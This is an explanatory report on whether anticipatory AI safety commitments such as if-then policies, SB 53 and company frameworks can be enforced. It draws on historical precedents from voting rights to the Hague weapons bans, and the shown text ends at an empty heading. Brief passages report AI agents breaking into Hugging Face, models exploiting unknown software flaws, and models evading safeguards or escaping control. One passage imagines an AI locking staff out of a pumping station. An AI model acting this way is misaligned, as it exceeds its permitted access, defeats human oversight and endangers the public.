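# How enforceable are AI safety commitments when the risks they target have not yet appeared

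## What it takes to enforce a rule against a future danger

An AI safety commitment is a stated promise to limit a risk from artificial intelligence. Companies and governments make these commitments in forms ranging from press releases to treaty articles. Many of the best-known ones are anticipatory rules, adopted before the harm they address had occurred. When AI companies first published policies on AI-assisted weapons in late 2023, the danger was forecast for models that did not yet exist.

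Some of the forecasts have since come true. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law, describes once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns" and gives the example of models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Whether anyone enforces a rule against a future danger once that danger arrives is therefore now a practical question, and answering it requires a few distinctions.

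### The forms a commitment can take

A pledge is a public promise with no legal force. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

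A company safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The oldest, from September 2023, is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a "voluntary framework". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

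Contracts and settlements bind named parties, usually because each side gets something. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement with California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced Delaware's decision a day later. According to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, one of the Delaware terms requires OpenAI's for-profit company to put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.

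A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The main example in this report is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. A treaty binds states, which must then bind the companies. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

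A voluntary promise can become a legal requirement. SB 53 gives legal weight to developers' own safety frameworks, and the White House accord leaves room for later laws on the same points.

### If-then commitments

Many frontier AI commitments are conditional. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024) called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" and relax if progress slows. It also called for the major companies to publish "if-then" commitments until regulation was complete, stating the specific safety measures they would take if tests found specific dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Later in 2024 he explained it to a wider public in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

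Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, a capability that triggers the duty. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky explains in footnotes that a substantial chance might be more than 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

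The "then" covers both use and storage. A developer whose model has crossed the tripwire may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this must not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

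An if-then commitment requires strong security and reliable refusals only once the dangerous capability arrives. These protections are expensive, and in 2024 people disagreed sharply about whether the capability was one year away or thirty. They can accept the commitment without settling that disagreement, because those who expect the capability soon can expect the protections soon, and those who doubt it will ever come can expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky also thought such commitments would help companies plan, since a company that forecasts when it will reach the tripwire knows how long it has to get ready.

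But the deferral makes enforcement harder, because the commitment takes effect when the developer has just built its most capable model and has the most to gain from selling it. Karnofsky's primer warns against relying on voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and suggests that early commitments might include an "escape clause" in case a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. Under his plan, auditors and regulation would strengthen enforcement later, and he thought regulation was imaginable in about two years.

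### From trigger to changed practice

Every commitment has a trigger, the condition that must be met before the commitment requires anything. The trigger is an AI capability in an if-then commitment and may be an accident in a reporting law. An enforcement chain of four further steps connects the trigger to any change in what a company does.

1. Detection: someone who can act on the breach, or who will tell someone who can, learns of it.
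2. A case: an official or a claimant chooses a law, gathers evidence and brings proceedings.
3. A penalty or order: a court or regulator imposes a cost, or tells the company what to do.
4. Compliance: the company changes its practice.

SB 53 has a provision for most of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report a "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophic risk materializing, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

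Critics see a gap in how violations are detected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues describe the law more favorably, as one that lets companies design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. These accounts are compatible, because a power to verify claims is useful even if no one checks them routinely. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer itself discovers an incident.

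Enforcement also requires all four steps to succeed, so a rule can fail more often than not even when each step is likely to work. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 80 percent of the time once the one before it had succeeded, all four would succeed only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

It also matters whether the chain of enforcement caused the change. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents its recent safety steps as voluntary and unilateral. Such a pause may reduce risk as much as a court order would. But no outsider compelled it, and if it is voluntary, no outsider can stop the company from ending it.

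### Two ways to measure the delay

How long does a rule take to work? There are two sensible places to start the clock. Let *A* be the date of the rule's adoption, *H* the date when the targeted harm first occurs, and *E* the date of the first effective enforcement. Then:

adoption lag = *E* − *A*

response lag = *E* − *H*

The interval *H* − *A* is how long the rule existed before the danger it targets appeared. It does not measure how diligently anyone enforced the rule.

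In a hypothetical case, a state passes a law in 2030 requiring anyone who lets an AI system run a water supply to keep a person able to switch it off. Nothing goes wrong for eighteen years. In 2048 a system locks the staff out of a pumping station, and in 2050 a court orders the operator to rebuild its controls, which it does. The adoption lag, from the law's passage to its enforcement, is twenty years, which makes the law seem unenforced. The response lag, from the lockout to enforcement, is two years, which is fairly quick for a first lawsuit. If the lockout had happened in 2031 and the other dates were the same, the adoption lag would still be twenty years, but the response lag would be nineteen, and the people who drank the water in between would have a real grievance.

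A filed complaint is not yet effective enforcement, so *E* is later than the date a complaint makes headlines. *H* can also be wrong if the first incident stayed secret. If nobody has enforced a rule yet, its lag is still growing. For example, a law adopted in 2030 with no case by 2050 has an adoption lag of at least twenty years. A survey that counted only rules with a completed case would make enforcement look faster than it is.

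If the harm has never occurred, there is no response lag, so a rule whose trigger has never been met has not failed just because it has never been used. An excellent rule and a worthless one would both have produced no cases, so the empty record should not change anyone's opinion of the rule.

It is hard to know whether a trigger has really never been met. A rule may go unused because it deters breaches or because nobody noticed one. If-then commitments also depend on who judges whether the trigger has been met. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule it out. The company that runs the tests may also prefer not to know. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the old one gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so would have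 meant very costly protections or even a pause. Evidence that a trigger remains unmet is much stronger when it comes from someone who would not bear the consequences of meeting it.

### Why anticipatory rules are harder to enforce

By contrast, most of what it takes to enforce a law against withholding wages is in place before any particular employer breaks it. The unpaid worker knows about the breach and has good reason to complain, and an office handles such complaints all year. Lawyers on both sides can predict roughly what a court will do.

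An anticipatory rule starts with almost none of this. Even after a breach, there may be no victim to complain, because the breach often consists of creating a risk. A model that could coach a poisoner injures nobody until a poisoner uses it, and the people in danger don't know they are at risk. The most likely sources of information are therefore the developer and its staff.

There is no precedent for enforcing such a rule, so nobody knows how a judge will read a phrase like "catastrophic risk". This makes the first case cost more to bring than later ones, and a loss may weaken the rule in those later cases. An agency that has never used a power may also lack the staff to use it well, and AI makes this worse because the evidence is so technical. Bengio and colleagues thought that national institutions would need far more funding and talent than almost any current plan would give them.

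Writing the trigger also took guesswork. Karnofsky's figures of 10 percent, $50,000 and six months are reasonable guesses, but there was no record of past incidents to check them against. Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its "ASL-3" protections, a set of security and anti-misuse measures. The company switched them on in May 2025 because its argument that the danger was small had become too weak to rely on. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross.

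Anthropic chose caution when it was unclear whether its model had crossed the line, so an uncertain trigger can still work if a company is willing to comply. If a company refuses, an enforcer would have to prove that the model had crossed the line, even if the company's own researchers could not agree that there was evidence of it.

### When the danger comes and nothing happens

If the danger arrives and no one enforces the rule, the failure could have come about in quite different ways, which call for different fixes.

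A rule may go unenforced because it does not cover what happened. In the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident when it results in injury or major property damage. That clause would not cover an AI system that escaped control but caused neither, though another clause, on models that deliberately evade safeguards, might. If no clause applies, nobody has broken the rule and the prosecutor is not at fault. The solution is to redraft the conditions that trigger the rule.

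The rule may also have applied, and the company ignored it. In that case the wording was adequate, and the problem was a failure to detect the violation, a lack of will to bring a case, or a penalty too small to matter. California makes a related accusation in its complaint against OpenAI, that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

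The remaining possibility, and the easiest to miss, is that someone changed the rule first. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on February 24, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Economists call this general pattern time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the one its maker prefers when the time comes to apply it.

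People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by rewriting its policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund note that an escape clause in a footnote had made the old commitments conditional in principle. A commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time.

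Karnofsky may well be right about the merits of the new policy, but the reader has the stronger argument about enforceability, because an enforcer has nothing to enforce if whoever owes a duty can delete it before it falls due. Enforceability therefore depends heavily on who can rewrite the commitment. A company can amend its own framework alone, whereas a contract normally needs the other party's consent and a statute needs a vote of the legislature. Anyone trying to work out afterwards what happened should start with the text in force on the day of the event, then ask whether its trigger was met and what the company did. Anthropic makes that text easy to find by publishing old versions of its framework with the changes marked.

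## How long legal protections have waited for enforcement

AI safety rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so the best evidence about delay comes from older legal protections. Most of these addressed harms that were already happening when lawmakers acted, unlike the anticipatory rules in the next section. Enforcement should have been easier because there were already victims and known offenders, but in several cases it still took decades.

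When the harm comes before the rule, the response lag includes years in which there was no rule to enforce, so the adoption lag is the fairer measure. Officials enforced some of these rules for a while and then stopped, so the lags below end when effective, lasting enforcement began.

### The right to vote, 1870 to 1965

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids denying anyone the vote because of race or former enslavement. Congress backed it almost at once with criminal penalties. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Political Participation* (1968), describes a May 1870 law under which an election official who wrongly refused a qualified voter's ballot faced a $500 fine or up to a year in prison. In 1871, Congress let federal courts appoint supervisors to watch elections.

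For a time, Black men in the South voted in large numbers despite killings and fraud. The Army had registered more than 700,000 of them in the late 1860s, and the region sent 14 Black representatives to Congress during Reconstruction, the period of federal control after the Civil War. But federal support then declined. The Supreme Court struck down central parts of the 1870 law in 1876, and Congress repealed most of what remained in 1894.

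Southern states meanwhile excluded Black voters without mentioning race. From 1890 Mississippi used a test in which an applicant had to give a "reasonable" interpretation of the state constitution, and the registrar decided what was reasonable. Other states followed with literacy tests and poll taxes, and the Democratic Party, whose nominees almost always won, closed its primaries to Black voters. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900.

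Black voters who sued won little. In 1903 the Supreme Court held, in *Giles v. Harris*, that it could not order officials to respect a purely political right. When the plaintiff sued for damages instead, he lost on technical grounds. Victories could be short-lived. After the Court ruled against whites-only primaries in 1944, South Carolina repealed all its primary laws so that the Democratic Party could claim to be a private club, free to exclude Black voters. A federal court rejected that claim. The party then required voters to swear support for racial segregation, and it took another lawsuit to stop this.

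The Civil Rights Act of 1957 let the federal government itself sue over racial discrimination in voting, and the acts of 1960 and 1964 strengthened that power. The suits were slow and succeeded in only a small share of the counties that were keeping Black people off the voter rolls.

Before 1965, literacy tests stayed in force while lawsuits against them continued, so long lawsuits suited registrars. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 shifted the wait from voters to the states. It suspended literacy and similar tests in six Southern states and 40 counties of North Carolina, without requiring proof of discrimination in each county. A state that wanted its tests back had to persuade a federal court in Washington that it had not used them to discriminate in the previous five years. The attorney general could also send federal examiners to list voters directly.

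In Mississippi, registration among Black residents of voting age rose from 6.7 percent before the Voting Rights Act to 59.8 percent by September 1967. Across the South, federal examiners had listed about 151,000 nonwhite voters by the end of that year. Justice Department officials estimated that local registrars had added another 416,000 Black voters by May. Local officials therefore did most of the registering, presumably in part because they knew that federal examiners could register voters if they didn't.

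Some of this increase might have happened anyway, since civil rights groups were running registration drives across the region. State figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states* allow a rough check. The Black registration rate rose by an average of 28 percentage points in the six states where the act suspended tests, and by 11 points in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, where it did not. The second group started at about twice the rate of the first and so had less room to grow, but the difference is large.

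In an early review of the act, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that fear of violence or of losing a job still kept some people from trying to register.

### School desegregation, 1954 to 1970

The Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* on May 17, 1954, that states could not segregate public schools by race. Ten years later, fewer than 10 percent of Black pupils in the 17 Southern and border states attended school with white pupils, as Leeson (1964) reported in *Fewer Than One in Ten Negroes Attending Schools with Whites*. In the border states the share was 54.8 percent in 1963–64, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, but it was about 1.2 percent in the 11 states of the former Confederacy, where four-fifths of school districts had not begun to desegregate.

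The Court had contributed to the delay with a second ruling, in 1955, which asked for desegregation "with all deliberate speed" and let local school boards set the timetable, supervised by federal district judges. Black families therefore had to sue one district at a time, often at some risk. The Equal Justice Initiative describes white opponents who bombed and murdered activists, voted to close or defund public schools, and moved their children to private ones. Prince Edward County in Virginia, a defendant in the original cases, shut its public schools in 1959 rather than obey a desegregation order. Louisiana enacted 131 measures on race and schools in the decade after *Brown*.

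Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in any program that receives federal money, and lets the government cut off the funds. The threat became much more serious in 1965, when Congress created a large program of aid to schools with poor children, many of them in the South. A district could now lose money by staying segregated, and the government did not have to wait for a family to sue.

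The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that many districts adopted a desegregation policy for the first time in the 1965–66 school year, but that very few Black children in the Deep South were actually in school with white children that year. After that, having an extra $100 per pupil in federal aid at stake (in 2003 dollars) raised the share of a district's Black pupils who attended school with whites by an estimated 7 to 11 percentage points. In 1969 the Supreme Court also told Mississippi districts to desegregate "at once". By 1970–71, about 86 percent of Black pupils in the 11 Southern states attended school with whites.

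The adoption lag was therefore ten years if measured to when Congress created the funding threat, and about sixteen if measured to when most Black pupils in the South had white schoolmates. Most pupils who started school in the year of *Brown* had left by the later date.

### Britain's factory children, 1802 to 1833

Around 20,000 apprentices worked in Britain's cotton mills in 1800, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Many were orphans, often under ten, whom poor-relief authorities had sent far from their home parishes. In 1802 Parliament limited apprentices to 12 hours of work a day and banned them from night work.

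The *Factory Act 1802* left enforcement to justices of the peace, unpaid local magistrates who were to appoint visitors to inspect the mills. Visitors could require a mill's master to call in medical help when an infectious disease broke out, and anyone who obstructed them faced a penalty. Owners also had to enter their mills in a public register.

The system broke down within a few years. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* recounts that justices in many counties appointed visitors at first but made fewer appointments over time, and that the remaining visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly failed to register, though Sir Robert Peel, the act's chief promoter, was one of the few who continued. A House of Lords committee documented the failure in 1819. Parliament passed a new act that year banning children under nine from cotton mills, and The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*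 records that the justices were left to enforce that act too.

The justices had little reason to act against mill owners. Nobody paid them for the work, and in mill districts they socialized with the owners and were sometimes owners themselves. The children could hardly complain, since their employer also housed and fed them.

After 31 years, Parliament created salaried inspectors through the *Factories Act 1833*. An inspector could jail someone for two months for refusing to pay a penalty. Inspectors also had to report every year and keep their proceedings uniform, which made it harder for their work to lapse unnoticed. But there were only four of them for several thousand mills, and many owners went on breaking the law, so general compliance took even longer than the 31-year wait for a competent enforcer.

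### Genocide, 1948 to 1998

The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948, three years after the end of the Holocaust. No international court convicted anyone of genocide until almost 50 years later, on September 2, 1998, when the UN's tribunal for Rwanda found Jean-Paul Akayesu guilty. Akayesu had been mayor of the Rwandan district of Taba during the massacres of 1994.

Much of the delay comes from the treaty itself. It provides for trials either in the country where the crime took place, which usually means asking a government to try its own leaders, or before an international criminal court, which did not yet exist. The UN began work on a permanent court soon after 1948, but the Cold War stalled it. National trials were possible once a regime had fallen. In 1979, for instance, Cambodia's new Vietnamese-backed government convicted Pol Pot of genocide in his absence,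 but few other countries took the trial seriously and he remained free.

After the Cold War, the Security Council could agree on temporary tribunals, first for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and then for Rwanda in 1994. Measured from the killing in Rwanda, the response lag was only about four years, which is respectable for a new court investigating a crime on that scale, but this measure leaves out earlier victims whom the convention had failed, including those of the Cambodian genocide in the 1970s.

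### Two protections that worked quickly

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which President Johnson signed on July 2, banned racial discrimination in hotels, restaurants and theaters. The Heart of Atlanta Motel, which refused Black guests, sued within hours to have it struck down. On July 22, a panel of three federal judges ordered the motel to comply, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on December 14. Some restaurants held out, especially in small towns, but many businesses in Southern cities had opened to Black customers by the end of that summer.

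The other law enforced quickly was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave companies until May 25, 2018, to prepare. That day the privacy group noyb filed a complaint about Google's Android phones, and a French group followed three days later. In January 2019 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million for failing to explain clearly how it used personal data or obtain valid consent for personalized advertising. The fine came eight months after the law took effect and two years and nine months after its adoption.

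| Protection | Adopted | Effective enforcement | Adoption lag | What blocked it | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteenth Amendment (voting) | 1870 | 1965 | 95 years | Local registrars had wide discretion, and lawsuits were slow or hopeless | Congress suspended the tests and authorized federal examiners |
| *Brown v. Board of Education* (schools) | 1954 | 1964 (funding threat) to about 1970 (most pupils) | 10 to 16 years | School boards controlled the pace, and families had to sue district by district | Federal money at stake, then stricter court orders |
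| Factory Act (child apprentices) | 1802 | 1833 | 31 years | Unpaid magistrates and visitors lost interest | Parliament paid for inspectors |
| Genocide Convention | 1948 | 1998 | almost 50 years | No international court existed, and governments would not try themselves | The Security Council created tribunals |
| Civil Rights Act, Title II (hotels and restaurants) | July 1964 | December 1964 | 5 months | A constitutional challenge | A Supreme Court ruling |
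| GDPR (personal data) | April 2016 | January 2019 | 2 years 9 months | Mostly the two-year preparation period | A fine by the French regulator |

### What the fast cases had

In all four slow cases, the people responsible for applying the rule were the people it was meant to restrain, or their neighbors. Southern registrars decided whether Black applicants qualified to vote, and segregated school boards planned their own desegregation. British magistrates oversaw mill owners they knew socially, and governments were supposed to prosecute genocide committed by governments. Each delay ended when an outsider took over enforcement. The protections themselves hardly changed. The Voting Rights Act, for example, enforced a right to vote that Black Southerners had held on paper since 1870.

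The protections that were enforced quickly had an independent enforcer from the start. The Justice Department could sue a segregated business under Title II without waiting for a customer to sue. The CNIL had been regulating the use of personal data since 1978, and the GDPR mainly gave it better rules and the power to impose far larger fines.

Prompt complaints helped. A traveler turned away by a motel knows it immediately, and noyb had its complaint ready before the law took effect. But prompt complaints cannot be the whole explanation, because Black citizens in the South also knew what was happening to them, and some went to court over it for decades. Their complaints went to officials who refused to help or judges who said they could not act.

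Title II was also hard to evade while appearing to comply, because a motel either rents the room or doesn't. A voter registrar, by contrast, could fail an applicant on a vague test, and a school board could adopt a desegregation plan and still admit almost no Black students. Complying also cost many owners little. Some had excluded Black customers mainly for fear that white customers would leave for a segregated competitor, and a law that covered the competitor too removed much of that fear.

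On the same day as its Google complaint, noyb filed similar GDPR complaints against Facebook and Instagram. These went to the regulator in Ireland, where the companies had their European headquarters. The Irish regulator did not announce fines until January 2023, more than four and a half years later, whereas the Google complaint took about eight months. The facts of the cases differed, and the Irish regulator had to settle disagreements with its counterparts in other countries. Even so, it is hard to attribute the whole gap to anything other than which regulator handled the case.

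### Can courts do it alone?

The school figures are central to a long debate about courts. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts can almost never produce major social change by themselves. Without their own money or police, they depend on other officials to carry out their rulings, and judges seldom move far ahead of elected politicians. Rosenberg's main evidence was the share of Black children in the 11 Southern states who attended school with whites. It rose from almost zero to 1.2 percent in the ten years when the courts acted nearly alone, and reached about 91 percent by 1972–73, after Congress and the executive had also acted.

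The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had reached a similar judgment in 1967, writing that ten years of litigation had produced "only token compliance". Rosenberg went further and argued that *Brown* also had little indirect effect. He found few signs that it had increased press coverage of civil rights or inspired the protest movement.

Critics attacked this second claim most. The historian David Garrow pointed to Montgomery, Alabama, where the activist Jo Ann Robinson warned the mayor of a possible bus boycott four days after the *Brown* decision. The boycott began in 1955 and ended with a court victory that relied on *Brown*. In *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of campaigns for equal pay, Michael McCann found that lawsuits helped organizers recruit members and bargain with employers even when the rulings themselves achieved little. The legal historian Michael Klarman argued that *Brown*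 provoked such a violent reaction among white Southerners that Northern voters, watching it on television, came to support the 1964 act.

Rosenberg's claim about direct effects is well supported where officials were determined to resist. His critics are probably right that *Brown* mattered to the movement that later won the 1964 act, though nobody can know how that movement would have fared without it. The border states also complicate his thesis, since more than half of their Black pupils were in school with whites before Title VI existed. A court ruling was often enough there because many officials were prepared to follow it. In the South, the share of Black pupils in school with whites rose most steeply when judges and federal officials were pressing for desegregation together, from about 32 percent in 1968–69 to 86 percent two years later.

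The dispute has limited importance for someone drafting a rule. Even if *Brown* led to the 1964 act by inspiring or enraging people, that took ten years, and no drafter could have planned on it.

### From chosen cases to a base rate

These six cases cannot show the typical delay before a legal protection is enforced. They are included because they are famous, and people remember the Fifteenth Amendment partly because the delay was so outrageously long. The many safety rules that inspectors began enforcing within a year get little attention. All six protections were also eventually enforced, so the set leaves out every rule that is still unenforced.

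Cases like these can still show what causes delay, especially when a comparison within one case keeps most other factors the same. For example, the Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests in some states but not others, and school districts with more federal money at stake desegregated further. Comparing fast cases with slow ones gives weaker evidence, because a case about a hotel and a case about genocide differ in too many ways.

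The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. Congress banned racial discrimination in inns and theaters in 1875, but the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1883. Measured from 1875, equal access to a motel room took 89 years, which makes Title II a slow case rather than a fast one.

Estimating a base rate for enforcement requires choosing a type of law first and then finding every example of it. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) did this in *The World Price of Insider Trading* for laws against insider trading, which means using confidential information about a company to profit on its shares. They asked the stock exchanges of 103 countries whether and when their country had banned it, and when prosecutors had first used the law, if ever. Of these countries, 87 had a law, and only 38 of those had ever prosecuted anyone. Before 1990, 34 had a law and 9 had prosecuted.

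*When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) gives dates for the adoption and first enforcement of insider trading laws in the 55 countries it analyzes more closely. By the end of 1998, 53 of these countries had a law and 35 had enforced it, after a median wait of five years. The wait was one year in the United Kingdom, 23 in Malaysia and 27 in the United States. The other 18 countries had not yet enforced their laws. A standard survival estimate, which counts them as unfinished waits, puts the median at about eight years.

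This base rate covers only one kind of law, and it overstates enforcement because it counts a first prosecution even if it failed. Still, it may be more relevant to AI than the civil rights cases. Investors who lose money to an insider rarely find out, so enforcement depends on a public authority looking for violations, as it would if a company secretly skipped a safety test.

Mexico banned insider trading in 1975 but did not formally accuse anyone of it until 2002. In *Insider Trading and Corporate Governance in Latin America*, Cruces and Kawamura (2005) acknowledge that such a record could in theory mean that nobody broke the law. But they cite formal evidence from Mexico, and market talk across the region, that insider trading was common and went unpunished.

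Bhattacharya and Daouk suggest that these laws go unused because of a lack of political will, weak regulators, a high burden of proof or unfriendly courts. Their statistics partly support this. Prosecution was more likely when a country scored higher on law and order and on the quality of its bureaucracy, but it was also more likely when its corruption score was worse, which is hard to explain.

Their research also tested whether passing a law has any effect before someone enforces it. One measure was the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares, which should fall if investors feel better protected. The 2002 study found that it did not change when a country banned insider trading, but fell significantly after the first prosecution. The later paper found that in emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country passed a law and did not enforce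 it.

Their explanation is that some people obey a law even when nobody enforces it. Honest insiders stop trading, so the dishonest ones who remain face less competition and make more from their secrets, which gives them more reason to look for better ones. Ordinary investors can end up worse off than if all insiders had broken the law. The estimated effect, roughly one to two and a half percentage points of return a month, is too large to accept as stated, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

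The argument is also limited to cases where the forbidden act protects the person who does it from others who do the same, as carrying a gun might in a lawless town. It does not apply to pollution, because a factory can't protect itself from its neighbor's smoke by adding its own. It might well apply to a race to build more capable AI, since a company that holds back under an unenforced rule falls behind rivals who ignore it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

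## What happened to rules written before the danger arrived

The closest precedents for AI safety rules are international agreements about technologies that barely worked, or had not yet done the damage people feared, when governments signed. In 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague and agreed to two such bans, on gas shells and on bombing from the air. No army could do either well at the time, but within 16 years armies were using both.

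### Gas at Ypres

In *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A convention on land warfare from the same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons, regardless of how they were delivered. Few lawyers connected this ban with gas. Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, surveys legal commentary from before the First World War and finds that most writers were thinking of contaminated wells, rivers and food.

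According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, French troops fired tear gas grenades from August 1914, and German troops fired irritant shells in October 1914 and January 1915, all to little effect. The Germans then looked for another way to deliver gas. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, they opened more than 5,700 cylinders and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine into the Allied trenches.

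*Germany's Use of Chemical Warfare in World War I* recounts Germany's argument that the Hague texts did not cover the attack because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles. Within a month, a British member of parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, the junior war minister, replied that the terms covered only projectiles, but that "the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, 1915). The German reading is closer to the wording, though the British reading better fits the purpose, and no court had the power to choose between them.

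Better wording probably would not have prevented the attack. The general ban on poison made no exception for cylinders, but German lawyers argued that gas was not poison. Armies later delivered most of the war's gas in artillery and mortar rounds, which were clearly projectiles. For those, German lawyers relied on the word "sole", arguing that a shell that also scattered fragments, or was mainly meant to disable the enemy, had another object besides spreading gas.

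These arguments also came mostly after the event. Vec reports that historians have found no documents showing why Germany decided to use gas at Ypres. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the attack, said in the 1920s that the war minister had personally checked that it was legal. Germany also claimed to be retaliating for French use of gas, though it would not have needed that defense if the attack was lawful.

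Almost nobody tried to enforce the declaration. The British commander complained in a dispatch that Germany had broken its Hague promises, but Vec finds few official protests and none from France, which was acquiring gas of its own. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September. When the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed for an end to gas warfare in February 1918, the Allies replied that their own use was a reprisal. By the end of the war, gas had killed or injured roughly 496,000 people from France, Germany, Britain and the United States alone. Germany never withdrew from the declaration, although any party could do so on a year's notice.

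The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and did not mention projectiles.

### Bombing from the air

The delegates of 1899 worded their other ban, *Declaration (IV,1)*, more broadly. It prohibited attacks from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature", so it would have applied to airplanes, which did not yet exist. Its weakness was that it lasted only five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for a temporary ban because balloons could not yet drop bombs accurately, but later aircraft might, and so shorten wars.

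The ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired in September 1905. Two years later, a second conference at The Hague renewed it until the end of a third conference, which never met. Aircraft had improved by then, and this made many states more cautious, especially the great powers, according to a note by two legal scholars reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*, 17 states had joined by August 1914, including some, such as Haiti and Luxembourg, that were not expected to bomb anyone.

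In 1911 an Italian airman bombed targets near Tripoli during Italy's war with Turkey. The next year, newspapers reported that a bomb from an Italian airship had killed four noncombatants. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, then reviewed the relevant law. Turkey had signed the declaration banning bombing from the air, but Italy had not. The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, so neither country had to observe it.

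Both countries did have to observe another rule from 1907. The delegates had added the words "by whatever means" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns, specifically to cover attacks from the air. Those words still applied as aircraft developed, but limiting the ban to "undefended" towns made much less sense. That limit suited a time when an army had to get past a town's defenders before it could do much harm, but aircraft could fly over them. During the First World War, German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians.

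### Germ weapons without inspectors

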